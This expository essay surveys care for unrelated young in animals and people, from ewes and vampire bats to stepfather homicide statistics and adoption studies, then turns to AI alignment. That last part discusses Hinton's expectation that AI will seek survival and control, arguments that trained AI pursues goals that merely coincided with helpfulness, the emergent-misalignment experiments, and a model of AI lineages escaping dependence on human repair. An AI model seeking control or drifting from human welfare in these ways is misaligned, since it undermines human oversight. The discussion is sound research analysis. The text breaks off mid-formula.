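Virgins may learn only part of a mother's behaviour. *Wired for motherhood* reports that virgins living with a mother retrieved pups as fast as she did but didn't develop a mother's aggression. The mice in the barrier experiment came from an inbred strain whose members are almost genetically identical, so the experiment can't show whether virgins learn to care for kin more readily than for unrelated pups.

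### How a ewe learns her lamb

Many ewes in a flock give birth at about the same time, and their lambs can soon walk. A ewe learns her lamb's smell because she can't find the lamb by going back to a nest, the way a little auk finds its chick.

Poindron, Otal and colleagues (2010) describe in *Amniotic fluid is important for the maintenance of maternal responsiveness* how the ewe is attracted at birth to amniotic fluid, which surrounds the lamb in the womb and still covers its coat. Fluid from any lamb attracts her. While she licks the lamb, she learns its individual smell, and from then on she rejects any other lamb that tries to suckle. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved* reports that the same fluid repels ewes throughout pregnancy, so the attraction is new at birth.

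Two birth-related signals open this learning period. Late in pregnancy the balance of hormones shifts from progesterone towards oestrogen, and the lamb's passage through the birth canal then triggers a release of oxytocin. Kendrick and Keverne (1991), in *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, tested oestrogen and mechanical stimulation of the birth canal in ewes without ovaries. Two days of oestrogen alone did not make the ewes maternal or less aggressive towards lambs. When the researchers added five minutes of stimulation, ewes that had given birth before began to make the low bleats that mothers make to their lambs.

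The same stimulation can reopen the learning period after it has closed. In *Vaginocervical stimulation of Ewes induces the rapid formation of a new bond*, Lévy, Keller and colleagues (2010) let ewes bond with their own lambs for two hours, then took the lambs away and stimulated the birth canal for ten minutes. They then left 24 of the ewes with an unfamiliar lamb for two hours. The ewes bonded with the new lamb and kept their bond with their own. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that the method can help a ewe accept a strange lamb up to 27.5 hours after she gives birth. Pettifor explains in *A Biological Trick for Fostering Lambs and Kids* that farmers can use it to find mothers for orphans.

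A ewe evidently has room for more than one bond, so she must reject strange lambs because she has stopped learning new ones.

Preventing a ewe from learning her own lamb's smell can lead her to reject it, but doesn't seem to make her more willing to accept other lambs. Poindron and colleagues washed some newborn lambs and kept them in wire cages beside their mothers for four hours, so that the ewes couldn't lick them. Seven of 15 experienced mothers then rejected their own lamb, compared with none of ten whose lambs were neither washed nor caged. The treatment did not clearly increase the number that accepted another ewe's lamb.

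Ewes can also bond with lambs without giving birth. For *Successful fostering of orphan lambs by non-pregnant ewes induced to lactate* (1993), Mellor, Dingwall and King gave six ewes hormones for six weeks until they produced milk. Each then adopted an unfamiliar lamb, although the researchers had to restrain the ewes gently at first. One ewe had clearly bonded after 80 minutes, and at least one other took ten hours.

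### A bond with the mother

The vampire bat BD was unrelated to the pup she adopted, but she had spent weeks grooming and feeding its mother, Lilith.

Razik and colleagues filmed the vampire bat colony for about six hours a day and sometimes kept bats without food for 23 hours to see which others would feed them. The bats BD and Lilith groomed each other about equally, and did so more as the weeks passed. Vampire bats beg for food by licking another bat's mouth, and Lilith did 47% of her mouth-licking with BD.

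BD began caring for the pup while Lilith was still alive. As Lilith groomed and fed it less, BD did more of both and appeared to start nursing it. In the week she died, Lilith spent 96 minutes begging from seven females, up from two minutes the week before. After Lilith's death, BD groomed the pup for an extra 47 seconds an hour and fed it for an extra 15 seconds an hour. BD's rank in the colony for grooming other adults fell from third to ninth, and her rank for sharing food with them fell from eighth to twelfth.

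A single case like this can show that adoption doesn't require kinship or, apparently, a recent birth, but not that BD's bond with Lilith caused the adoption. BD may just have got used to the pup, as virgin rats do. Such a bond isn't always necessary, either. In 1978 Uwe Schmidt reported that unfamiliar females in his captive colony had adopted pups whose mothers died on the way to the laboratory, and had also begun to produce milk.

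Captivity may have made the adoption more likely. One other female, BSCS, noticeably increased her grooming of the orphan. Both she and BD had spent almost two years in captivity for an earlier study. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson watched wild vampire bats for more than 400 hours and never saw a female nurse another female's pup.

A few more orphans would provide a much better test. If each of 21 females were equally likely to adopt, the mother's main grooming partner would adopt in one case in 21. If such partners adopted two of four orphans, the probability of that by chance would be about 1%. To separate the effect of the partner's bond with the mother from that of her familiarity with the pup, researchers could keep her away from the pup until its mother was gone.

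Infants may also make care easier for their mothers' friends. *Discriminative reactions to behaviour and social attributes of non-mother individuals* (2026) reports that wild Japanese macaque infants reacted more positively to handlers who often groomed with their mothers, and were less likely to leave or cry. However, the infants cried more often when close kin handled them.

### Growing up together

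In people, too, familiarity seems to serve as a cue to kinship. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the brain estimates how closely related we are to each person we know well, and that this estimate influences how willing we are to help them and how much the thought of sex with them disgusts us.

Researchers tested two cues that children might use to recognize siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which among our ancestors nearly always meant that the baby was a sibling. A younger child could not have seen its older siblings as newborns, so it must rely on something else, such as how many years they live together while growing up.

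The researchers measured altruism by asking 154 people, aged about 18 on average, how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. The answers covered 287 siblings. People were more altruistic towards siblings they had lived with for longer when the cue from the mother was absent (a correlation of 0.41), but when it was present, altruism was high however long they had lived together. The researchers estimated that 14 to 18 years of living together had about the same effect as the cue from the mother. Disgust at incest followed a similar pattern, as expected if the same estimate of kinship affects both altruism and disgust.

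Siblings close in age usually live together for longer, and they might help each other more because they are close in age. The researchers therefore allowed for the sibling's age when the two began living together. Years together still predicted altruism, though less strongly (0.25).

These cues can also make unrelated children feel like kin. Participants were also more altruistic towards older step- and adoptive siblings they had lived with for longer (a correlation of 0.38), even though they knew these siblings were not blood relatives. The sample was only 22 siblings, so this is weak evidence on its own. But *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also reports that living together influences sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness does. Unrelated children who grow up together, for example in the same crèche, are also less likely to marry each other.

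The study can't show whether seeing one's mother care for an adopted newborn has the same effect. Lieberman and colleagues counted the cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling since its birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother, without asking what the participant had seen. An adopted newborn would therefore count as a sibling without the cue, even if the participant had watched their mother feed it every day.

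Beliefs about kinship also matter more for helping than the paper's main text suggests. Among people with older siblings, belief about relatedness still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for the years siblings had spent together (0.29). Years together only weakly predicted altruism after they controlled for belief (0.12, p = 0.06). For disgust at incest, years together mattered more than belief. People may therefore come to feel that an adopted brother is family and still help him a little less because they know he is adopted.

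### How foster mothers bond

A foster mother has neither grown up with the baby she takes in nor seen her own mother care for it. Bick, Dozier and colleagues (2013), in *Foster Mother–Infant Bonding*, studied 43 foster mothers and their infants, who were eight and a half months old on average. They tested the pairs within two months of placement and again about three and a half months later, by which time ten of the infants had left.

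At both stages, the researchers measured how much the oxytocin in the mother's urine changed over half an hour of cuddling. They also recorded her brain's electrical response to photographs of her foster infant and two other infants. They measured the P3, a wave that appears about a third of a second after someone sees a picture and is larger when the picture holds their attention. They also rated how much delight she showed in playing with the infant and interviewed her about her commitment to it.

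Even in the first two months, the mothers responded more strongly to their own foster infant than to the others. Mothers whose oxytocin rose more during the cuddle showed more delight at both stages. In the early stage, they also responded more strongly to infants' faces in general. A few months later, a larger rise in oxytocin was instead associated with a larger difference between the mothers' responses to their own foster infant and to the others. Bick and colleagues suggest that this shift may reflect a growing bond with one particular child.

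The evidence for a shift is weak. Cuddling did not reliably raise oxytocin across the group, and a mother's change in oxytocin at one stage did not predict her change at the other. If we compare the published estimates and treat the two stages as independent, the weaker link with infants in general could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), and the stronger link with the mother's own foster infant is borderline (p ≈ 0.05). The study also had no comparison group. Bick and Dozier had earlier found that mothers produce oxytocin even when they cuddle an unfamiliar child.

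The mothers' average response to the other infants did not fall over the months. These results don't suggest that the mothers were rejecting other children the way a ewe rejects other lambs, though paying attention to a photograph is very different from giving care.

Average commitment was 3.45 on a five-point scale at first and 4.18 among the mothers who still had their infants at the later stage. Commitment was not clearly linked to oxytocin at either stage. The interview asked about long-term plans and how much the mother would miss the child, and her answers may depend on things other than the pleasure of holding the child, such as whether she expects to keep it. The study still fits the view in *Brain plasticity in pregnancy and the postpartum period* that people can bond with a child without a pregnancy.

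### Conditions that widen or narrow care

Besides experience, a carer's hunger and her own young can affect whether she accepts a stranger. The evidence on hunger comes mainly from the virgin mice that attacked pups when hungry. *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation* found that underfed ewes were more aggressive to strange lambs than to their own. But it compared experienced mothers with first-time mothers, so it doesn't show whether hunger made the ewes choosier.

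| Condition | Effect on care | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exposure | Widens | Young female rats begin to care after one day with pups, adult males after seven | Moderate for fast learning, weak for lasting effects |
| Repeated contact | Widens | Experiments on rats and mice; years of living with step- and adoptive siblings | Strong in rodents, though the timing varies; moderate in people |
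| Bond with the parent | Widens | BD's adoption; friends of dead chimpanzee mothers who adopted quickly | Weak, because nobody has separated the bond from familiarity with the infant |
| A model to copy | Widens | Virgin mice that watched mothers through a transparent barrier | Strong in mice |
| Low cost | Widens | Outside cooperative breeders, more allonursing in species that bear litters | Moderate, from comparisons between species |
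| Exclusive bonding | Narrows | Ewes that reject strange lambs within hours of birth | Strong in sheep; not shown in foster mothers |
| Rival offspring | Narrows | Adopters on Pingelap mostly had one child or none; the bonobo Marie groomed her own daughters far more than the infant she adopted | Weak, from observation only |
| Scarcity | Narrows | Hungry virgin mice that attacked pups | Moderate in virgin mice, weak elsewhere |

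## Whether people treat adopted and stepchildren as their own

People can grow attached to a child who isn't genetically theirs and still do less for that child than they would for their own. But care doesn't depend only on relatedness. Stepchildren and children adopted by strangers fare differently, even though both have a relatedness of about zero to the stepparent or adoptive parent.

### Killings by stepfathers

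The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, in *The “Cinderella effect”*, summarise police records of men who beat children under five to death in Canada between 1974 and 1990. Genetic fathers killed 74 children in 28.3 million child-years (a child-year is one child living with a genetic father or stepfather for one year). Stepfathers, including mothers' live-in boyfriends, killed 55 in 0.17 million. Genetic fathers therefore killed 2.6 children per million child-years and stepfathers killed 321.6, a rate more than 120 times as high.

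Both risks were very low. At these rates, a child living with a stepfather from birth to age five had about a 1 in 620 chance of dying this way, compared with 1 in 77,000 for a child living with a genetic father. Daly and Wilson stress that most step-parents try hard to be fair. They see the killings as the extreme end of a much more common difference in feeling. *Paternal Filicide in Sweden* (2024) sets out the reasoning that a parent's love for a child should hold back violence when they are in conflict, so violence is more likely where that love is missing.

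Even if officials are readier to blame a stepfather than a father for a suspicious death, that bias can't plausibly explain the whole gap in recorded rates. For the true rates to be equal, Canadian fathers would have had to beat about 9,100 young children to death, rather than the 74 recorded.

A more serious problem is that the estimated risk depends on which men count as stepfathers. *Child homicides by stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, 2018) examined killings in England and Wales from 2000 to 2015. Genetic fathers killed 176 children under five and stepfathers killed 50, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In three large surveys, 1.77% of under-fives in two-parent families lived with a stepfather, so genetic fathers outnumbered stepfathers by about 55 to 1. The risk from a stepfather was therefore about 16 times the risk from a genetic father (55 divided by 3.5).

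However, the police sometimes recorded a mother's casual boyfriend as a stepfather even when he lived elsewhere, while the surveys counted only men in the household. This mismatch makes stepfathers look more dangerous than they are. Stepfathers also tend to be younger than genetic fathers, and younger men in both groups are more likely to kill. The table shows the risk from stepfathers as a multiple of the risk from genetic fathers after each correction, with 95% ranges in brackets.

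| Fathers compared | Children under 5 | Children aged 5–17 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the police records | 16.1 (11.5–22.5) | 1.9 (1.2–3.1) |
| All, allowing for the man's age | 9.7 (6.7–14.0) | 1.8 (1.1–3.1) |
| Only men living with the child | 11.3 (5.9–21.9) | 1.0 (0.3–3.3) |
| Only men living with the child, allowing for age | 5.8 (2.9–11.8) | 1.0 (0.3–3.6) |

The last two rows rest on few cases. For about half of the killings of under-fives, the analysis had no information on whether the man lived with the child, and only 11 of the men known to have lived with the child were stepfathers. The correction for age is also crude, because for young children it only separates men under about 24 from older men.

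Daly replies in *“Cinderella effects” in lethal child abuse are genuine and large* (2022) that many studies in several countries, including Britain, have found that stepparents fatally beat children at 100 or more times the rate genetic parents do. Nobes, in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”* (2023), accepts that young stepchildren are at greater risk but thinks other differences between the families probably explain most or all of the added risk.

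The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests, because Daly and Wilson count only beatings, while the figure of 16 covers every kind of killing. In the newer British records, stepfathers had beaten 39% of their young victims and genetic fathers 18%, which raises the ratio for beatings to about 34, or about 21 if shaking counts as beating. The ratio also depends on the period. Killings of young children by stepfathers fell from 131 in 1977–1990 to 50 in 2000–2015, a much steeper fall than for genetic fathers, and Nobes and colleagues concede that the ratio for beatings may once have approached 100. The two sides mainly disagree about why stepfathers have the higher rate.

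### Whether the step-relationship is the cause

Daly and Wilson found that poverty made abuse more likely but was only weakly linked, if at all, to having a step-parent, so it couldn't explain why stepchildren were abused more often. Nobes and colleagues point out that the pair tested only three alternative explanations (income, family size and the mother's age), all in one 1985 study. Other possible explanations include the father's age and background. In Canadian records from 1996 to 2002, stepfathers who killed were 27 years old on average, compared with 34 for genetic fathers, and had much worse criminal records. *The murder of children by fathers in the context of child abuse*, a study of 26 deaths, likewise found that the stepfathers had more disrupted and disadvantaged backgrounds. *Child Abuse By Stepparents* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed Colombian data on physical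 abuse and also attributed stepfathers' higher rates of violence to differences such as the man's age.

A man's age or criminal past can't easily explain why he hurts one child in his home and spares another. Daly and Wilson cite three studies of abusive households that contained both stepchildren and the couple's own children. Only the stepchildren suffered abuse in 10 of 10 households in the first study, 9 of 10 in the second and 19 of 22 in the third. The total, 38 of 42, is striking, though the samples are small and the largest comes from an undergraduate thesis. The stepchildren were nearly always the eldest, whereas in families with only genetic children the youngest were slightly more likely to be victims.

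The comparison shows that something about being a stepchild matters, but it doesn't by itself show that genes do. The man had usually known his own child since birth and met his stepchild later. He had also chosen to have his own child, or at least fathered it, while the stepchild came with his partner.

Nobes and colleagues also argue that relatedness doesn't change as a child grows, so if it were the cause, older stepchildren should be at greater risk too, yet the excess largely disappears after the age of four. But deaths provide little evidence of how stepfathers treat older children, because a blow that kills a baby may only bruise a ten-year-old. In the British records, fathers beat only one child over four to death.

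The size of the effect also varies between countries. One group of researchers reported no excess risk to Swedish stepchildren, but had compared very young victims with a much older sample of the population. Daly and Wilson (2001) corrected this mistake in *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination* and found that step-parents killed children at 8.4 times the rate of genetic parents. This figure covers all killings, so it is not directly comparable with the Canadian one. They speculate that the Swedish welfare state leaves step-parents with fewer obligations to resent, but nobody has tested this properly.

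In research led by the anthropologist Ryan Schacht, stepchildren did no worse than children in single-parent homes and better than their own half-siblings (reported in Smith 2021). A step-parent may do less for a child than a genetic parent would and still leave the child no worse off than with a single parent.

### What stepfathers give, and why

Most studies of everyday care find that stepchildren get somewhat less care than genetic children. Daly and Wilson cite observations in a Trinidadian village, where stepfathers spent less time with children than genetic fathers and more of their interactions were hostile. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, stepfathers minded their stepchildren in camp but never played with them. American stepchildren receive less money for higher education, less routine medical and dental care, and less food than other children in families of similar means. In one set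 of interviews with well-established, middle-class American stepfamilies, 53% of stepfathers and 25% of stepmothers said they had any "parental feeling" for their stepchildren.

Evolutionary theory can more easily explain why stepfathers give less than why they give anything at all. Daly and Wilson think much of what stepfathers give is mating effort, a way for a man to win or keep the children's mother.

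The anthropologists Kermyt Anderson, Hillard Kaplan and Jane Lancaster tested this idea in 1999 by sorting children by whether they were the man's own and whether their mother was his current or a former partner. If men invest only for the child's sake, it shouldn't matter whether they are still with the mother, but if they invest only to please her, they should neglect their own children after a separation. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, the researchers asked men about money for college, other spending and time with their children. In Cape Town they asked Xhosa high school students about the money, time and help with homework that they got from father figures. Both motives seemed to matter, since men gave more to genetic children than to stepchildren, and more to a current partner's children than to a former partner's.

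*Whose children matter?*, a 2026 study of late-life divorce in Sweden, describes "swapping families", in which parents move time, money and emotional support from the children of an earlier relationship to those of a new one. Fathers have been especially prone to this. The children who lose out are still the father's own, so relatedness doesn't guarantee care. But a man usually lives with his current partner's children and sees less of those from his earlier relationship, so familiarity could explain part of the pattern even if he isn't trying to please the mother.

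Young Israelis often travel abroad for months after military service, and those raised with a stepfather received more money for the trip than those raised with a stepmother. Segal, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?*, take this as further evidence of mating effort, in which men invest in stepchildren to keep a partner. But the finding is hard to interpret, because a child with a stepfather usually lives with its own mother, and the money may well have come from her.

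### How adoptive parents compare

Most researchers who argued that children do best with their biological parents had relied on evidence from stepfamilies. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) instead studied families with two adoptive parents, using a national study of American children in kindergarten and first grade. They measured what parents provided for the child, how involved parents were with the school, and how often parents did things with the child, such as playing games or building things. Before any adjustment, adoptive parents invested more than parents in other kinds of family.

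Adoptive parents invested more partly because they were richer and better educated. After Hamilton and colleagues controlled for this, adoptive parents invested about as much overall as two genetic parents, and still did more in a few of the shared activities. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can give unrelated children only a weaker form of parental care. But the adoptive couples had worked hard to become parents, and many genetic parents had not, so the study may have compared keen parents with average ones.

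Some comparisons between families do not favour adoption. Segal and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Anne Case and others, which found that American families with biological children spent 5% more on food than families with adopted, step- or foster children. The disadvantage was the same for adopted children as for stepchildren and foster children.

Comparing children in the same family removes differences between families in income and enthusiasm. Gibson (2009), in *Differential parental investment in families with both adopted and genetic children*, found that American parents had invested more in their adopted children, especially in their education and personal lives. The adopted children also had more problems, including more arrests, more treatment for addiction or mental illness, and fewer years of schooling. Gibson concludes that parents gave them more because they needed more, rather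 than because they were favourites. Parents would presumably do the same for a genetic child in trouble, but testing whether they help both equally would require comparing adopted and genetic children with similar problems.

In time diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2007 to 2018, parents who had both adopted and biological children spent less time each day with the adopted ones, including less time one to one. Private schooling was more equal. For 90% of the children in such families, the parents had sent either all the siblings or none to private school. When parents sent only some of the siblings, the adopted child was less likely to go.

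Age could distort such comparisons if the adopted child is usually the older or younger one. Segal and colleagues avoided this by studying "virtual twins", unrelated children less than about nine months apart who had both joined the family by their first birthday. In 41 pairs, one child was adopted and the other was the parents' biological child. The parents rated both about equally on favourable traits but gave the adopted child higher scores for unfavourable ones. This gap could reflect parental bias or real differences between the children. The biological children did better on intelligence tests given by outside examiners, so at least one difference didn't depend on the parents' opinion.

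The differences between adopted and genetic children in these studies are fairly small, and they don't all favor the same group. "A weaker version of the care parents give genetic children" is therefore a poor description of adoptive parents' care, though it fits the average step-parent's care rather better.

Adoptive parents occasionally kill their children. Nobes and colleagues mention two one-year-olds killed by adoptive fathers in England and Wales over the 16 years. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates* (2022) lists 29 men who fatally battered young children in New South Wales between 1968 and 1981: 17 stepfathers, 11 genetic fathers and one adoptive father. Because few infants are adopted, we can't tell from these numbers whether the risk from adoptive fathers is closer to that from genetic fathers or from stepfathers.

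### Why adoption and step-parenthood differ

Gibson attributes the contrast to motive. People adopt because they want to be parents, but they usually become step-parents because they want a partner. Segal and colleagues call adoption by strangers a probable misfiring, in evolutionary terms, of the desire for offspring. On this view, the care is misdirected even though the carer knowingly chooses it.

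But adoption differs from step-parenthood in several other ways. Agencies screen applicants and reject some, while nobody screens a mother's new partner. Many children are adopted as babies, whereas a stepchild may be ten when the step-parent arrives. No other parent in the home has a stronger claim to an adopted child. The law gives adoptive parents the same duties as any parents, and relatives and neighbours expect them to treat the child as their own. A stepfather's role is much less clear, and the couple may argue for years over how much he should do for his partner's children. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that adoptive parents may even overcompensate because they know that others see their families as second best.

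Norms can also disadvantage adopted children. In Joan Silk's survey of adoption in Oceania, families with both biological and adopted children favoured the biological ones when dividing their land, although most adopters were close relatives of the child. American parents who adopt unrelated children come closer to treating them and their biological children equally.

Families formed with donated sperm, eggs or embryos help to separate these influences, because they combine them differently. The table describes typical cases.

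| Carer | Genetic tie | Sought this role | Screened as a parent | Child's age at arrival | Legal parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepfather | None | Often not | No | Any | Not unless he adopts |
| Adoptive parent | None | Yes | Yes | Infancy or later | Yes |
| Foster parent | None | Yes, for a time | Yes | Any | No |
| Father after sperm donation | None | Yes | Little | Birth | Usually |
| Mother after embryo donation | None | Yes | Little | Birth, after she carries the child | Yes |

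Segal and colleagues review a 1995 study in which the British psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues found that mothers who had conceived through IVF (fertilisation in a laboratory) or with donated sperm were warmer and more involved than mothers who had conceived naturally. The quality of adoptive parents' parenting was very similar to that of parents who had used either technique. However, a woman who conceives with donated sperm is the child's genetic mother, so her warmth is not evidence about care for unrelated children. Her husband's care would be, because he is not the child's genetic father, but pooling the two techniques puts him in the same group as genetic fathers.

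Embryo donation is a clearer test because neither parent is genetically related to the child. In 2007 Fiona MacCallum and colleagues compared 21 embryo donation families with IVF families, in which both parents are usually genetic parents, and found no difference in the quality of parenting. The embryo donation parents were also no more positive than adoptive parents, even though the mothers had been pregnant with the child. The study was small enough to have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that people who badly want a child can care for it well without a genetic tie or a pregnancy.

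Wanting the child is therefore the strongest candidate explanation. Screening looks less important, since donor families get little of it and seem to do well. Parents in donor families both want the child and have it from birth, so the evidence can't yet separate the effects of the two. Researchers could compare couples who adopted babies with equally eager couples who adopted five-year-olds, allowing for what the older children had been through. They could also compare stepfathers who moved in before the baby was born with those who arrived years later. If timing matters more than choice, the early stepfathers should treat the child much as a genetic father would.

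The effect of legal status is harder to isolate, because a stepfather who adopts his partner's child was probably already devoted to the child. If a country made it much easier for step-parents to adopt, researchers could test the effect better by comparing how much time and money stepfathers spent on the children just before and after the change. They could also compare how foster parents treat the same child before and after adopting.

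## What AI researchers conclude for systems that have no kin

Adoptive parents can care well for a child who is not genetically theirs, but they descend from people who raised children. An AI system has no such ancestors. Some AI researchers still think one could come to care for people, and they take parental care as their model.

### Hinton's mother and baby

The best-known proposal came from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said he wanted developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). He expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than people and to try to stay alive and gain control, and he thinks that people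 who try to keep them submissive will fail. He based his proposal on a mother and her baby because it was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do this. But he thought the instinct would last, because most AI systems that cared about people would not want to remove it and let people die. By October 2026 he was treating whether it would last as an open question. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he asked a festival audience in Tenerife whether a protective disposition could survive in a system that can rewrite its own code.

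*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that Hinton repeated the comparison with a mother and child three days later, in his Gödel Lecture in Vienna. He also said that developers should put as much effort into making AI kind as into making it intelligent. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) reports his view that an AI should see no bad behaviour until it knows enough about good behaviour to tell the difference. Developers now train systems on everything and correct them afterwards with human feedback, which he compared to painting over a rusty car.

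Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". According to TechSpot, LeCun describes systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within hardwired limits. The most important limits would be submission to humans and empathy, which he thinks would serve the same function as instincts in animals. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI.

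The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, as TechCentral.ie reports. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would feel what a mother feels, but a weaker one to doubt that it could reliably protect people, which is what Hinton mainly wants.

A baby's control over its mother is also less secure than the comparison suggests, since some mothers abandon newborns when conditions are bad. Hinton himself stresses in TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* (2025) how much evolution had to build into mothers for babies to have any control. Evolution also shaped babies' cries and faces to suit the adults they need to influence.

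### From triggers to machines

Hinton argues from who controls whom, and kinship plays little part in what he says. But the biology of care suggests a further argument, which runs as follows:

1. Care in a living animal depends on triggers such as a cry, a smell or a hormone, and none of these measures relatedness.
2. The same triggers can occur without kinship, so care also reaches unrelated young.
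3. A carer therefore doesn't have to be related to the individual it cares for.
4. An AI system with suitable triggers could therefore care for people.

According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun points out that parental instincts also lead humans and many other animals to protect helpless members of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trace morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which they think gradually widened to mates, kin and groups. They want to give AI a sense of self and the capacity for empathy, so that it puts human welfare first without being told to, while people keep the final decision.

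The evidence for the first three steps is good. Even virgin male mice stop attacking pups when researchers switch on their galanin cells. But this activates an existing circuit, which evolved because animals that responded to a crying infant were usually saving their own. The capacity for care may therefore have needed kinship to evolve, even if an animal can now care for unrelated young.

This objection is serious only if nothing else can do what kinship did. Engineers built cameras without the natural selection that produced eyes. But they knew what a lens had to do, and nobody can yet specify care for people nearly as precisely.

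### Evolution compared with training

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves its results on training tasks, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Natural selection likewise spreads genes that lead to more offspring. Both processes select for results, and the goals of the resulting animal or system can differ from what the process selected for.

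Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base much of their pessimism on this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Humans evolved to like sweet food because it supplied energy, and now they make sweeteners that supply almost none. They also evolved to want sex, and then invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful to want something that merely coincided with helpfulness during training. They argue that once the AI was powerful enough, it would pursue that instead, and everyone would die.

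In this comparison, misdirected care is a warning, because a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick shows how far a caring instinct can stray from what selection favoured. If an AI's caring triggers were equally loose, it might respond to people, but even more strongly to simulated people who are easier to please. Hinton compares people to the baby, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares compare human welfare to reproductive success, which natural selection favoured but the animal can end up neglecting.

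Soares argued in a 2022 essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, that human kindness depended on particular details of our ancestors' lives and brains, and that other minds could have solved the same problems without becoming kind. Animal evidence gives this argument some support. Ewes reject strange lambs within hours of giving birth, while Hawaiian monk seals nurse almost any pup, so even mammals with similar needs can differ greatly in whom they care for.

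Developers have options that evolution lacked. They can reward helpful behaviour directly, test a system in thousands of situations and retrain it when it fails. In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that researchers should study how individuals come to care about others as they grow up, because this happens reliably through learning and fairly crude inborn rewards. This is a fair reply to the claim that training is very unlikely to produce care. However, developers can still reward only what they can observe, and a system may behave well for reasons that later stop applying.

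Experiments can partly test whether care taught in a few cases would spread to others. The best-known experiments trained language models to do harm instead. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't been told about. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples contained the same code but the users had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The model seems to have generalised the apparent purpose of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

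OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo most of the damage. That is encouraging, but these models had already learned to be helpful before the harmful training, and restoring good behaviour may be much easier than creating it.

### Copying the brain's social instincts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, hopes to find out how the brain produces compassion so that developers can build something similar. He divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and a part that steers the learning with inborn drives, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part works rather like the reward in AI training, and it includes the medial preoptic area, the hub of the care network in mice.

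An inborn circuit has no way to identify in advance which of a person's later thoughts will be about a friend in pain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketches how the brain might solve this problem. Simple inborn detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face or voice. The learning part of the brain comes to predict when these detectors will respond, so that just thinking about someone can set them off. While the detectors are active, the steering part treats a feeling evoked by the thought as the other person's, and can make a friend's pleasure rewarding.

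No step in this process depends on relatedness, so in principle it could work in an AI. But the process is a hypothesis about the brain that few experiments have tested. In Byrnes's account, the same process can also make an enemy's suffering pleasant, so an AI that had it would need to treat people as friends.

### Substitutes for kinship

Kinship led parental care to evolve and also kept it directed mostly at parents' own young, because parents who neglected them left fewer descendants. For AI, something else would have to keep care directed at the intended recipients, and each of the main candidates could fail.

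| Substitute | How it could keep care on people | How it could fail | Parallel in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training rewards actions that benefit people | The reward matches people's welfare only in training | Birds that feed whatever is in the nest |
| Signals of need | The system responds to signs of distress | Someone imitates the signs, or the system hides them | Cuckoo chicks |
| Dependence | The system needs people for repairs or resources | The system learns to manage alone | Carers that help only while they get something back |

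Two papers from November 2026 examine these failures in detail, one with a mathematical model of selection and the other with small neural networks.

### When AI depends on people for repairs

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems as competing lineages, each made up of many copies of the same software. A copy can either use a fraction c of its resources to help people or use all of them to make more copies. In each round of training and deployment, a failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability p. People then restore helpful copies with probability s and the others with probability 1 − s.

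Helping people works like insurance, because it slows a lineage's growth in normal times but saves more of it after a failure. If people never misjudge a copy and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours helping in a share p/c of cases, up to 100%, where p is the share of rounds with a failure and c is the proportion by which helping reduces growth. If failures occur in 2% of rounds and helping reduces growth by 5%, that share is 40%. It falls to about 28% if people judge correctly only 90% of the time. At that accuracy, it reaches zero once the lineage's own capacity for repair is about 23% of what people provide.

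People can also reward helpful copies in normal times, for example with hardware or money. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns, and let r = 2s − 1, the difference between a helpful copy's chance of a reward and an unhelpful copy's. Selection then favours helping all the time if:

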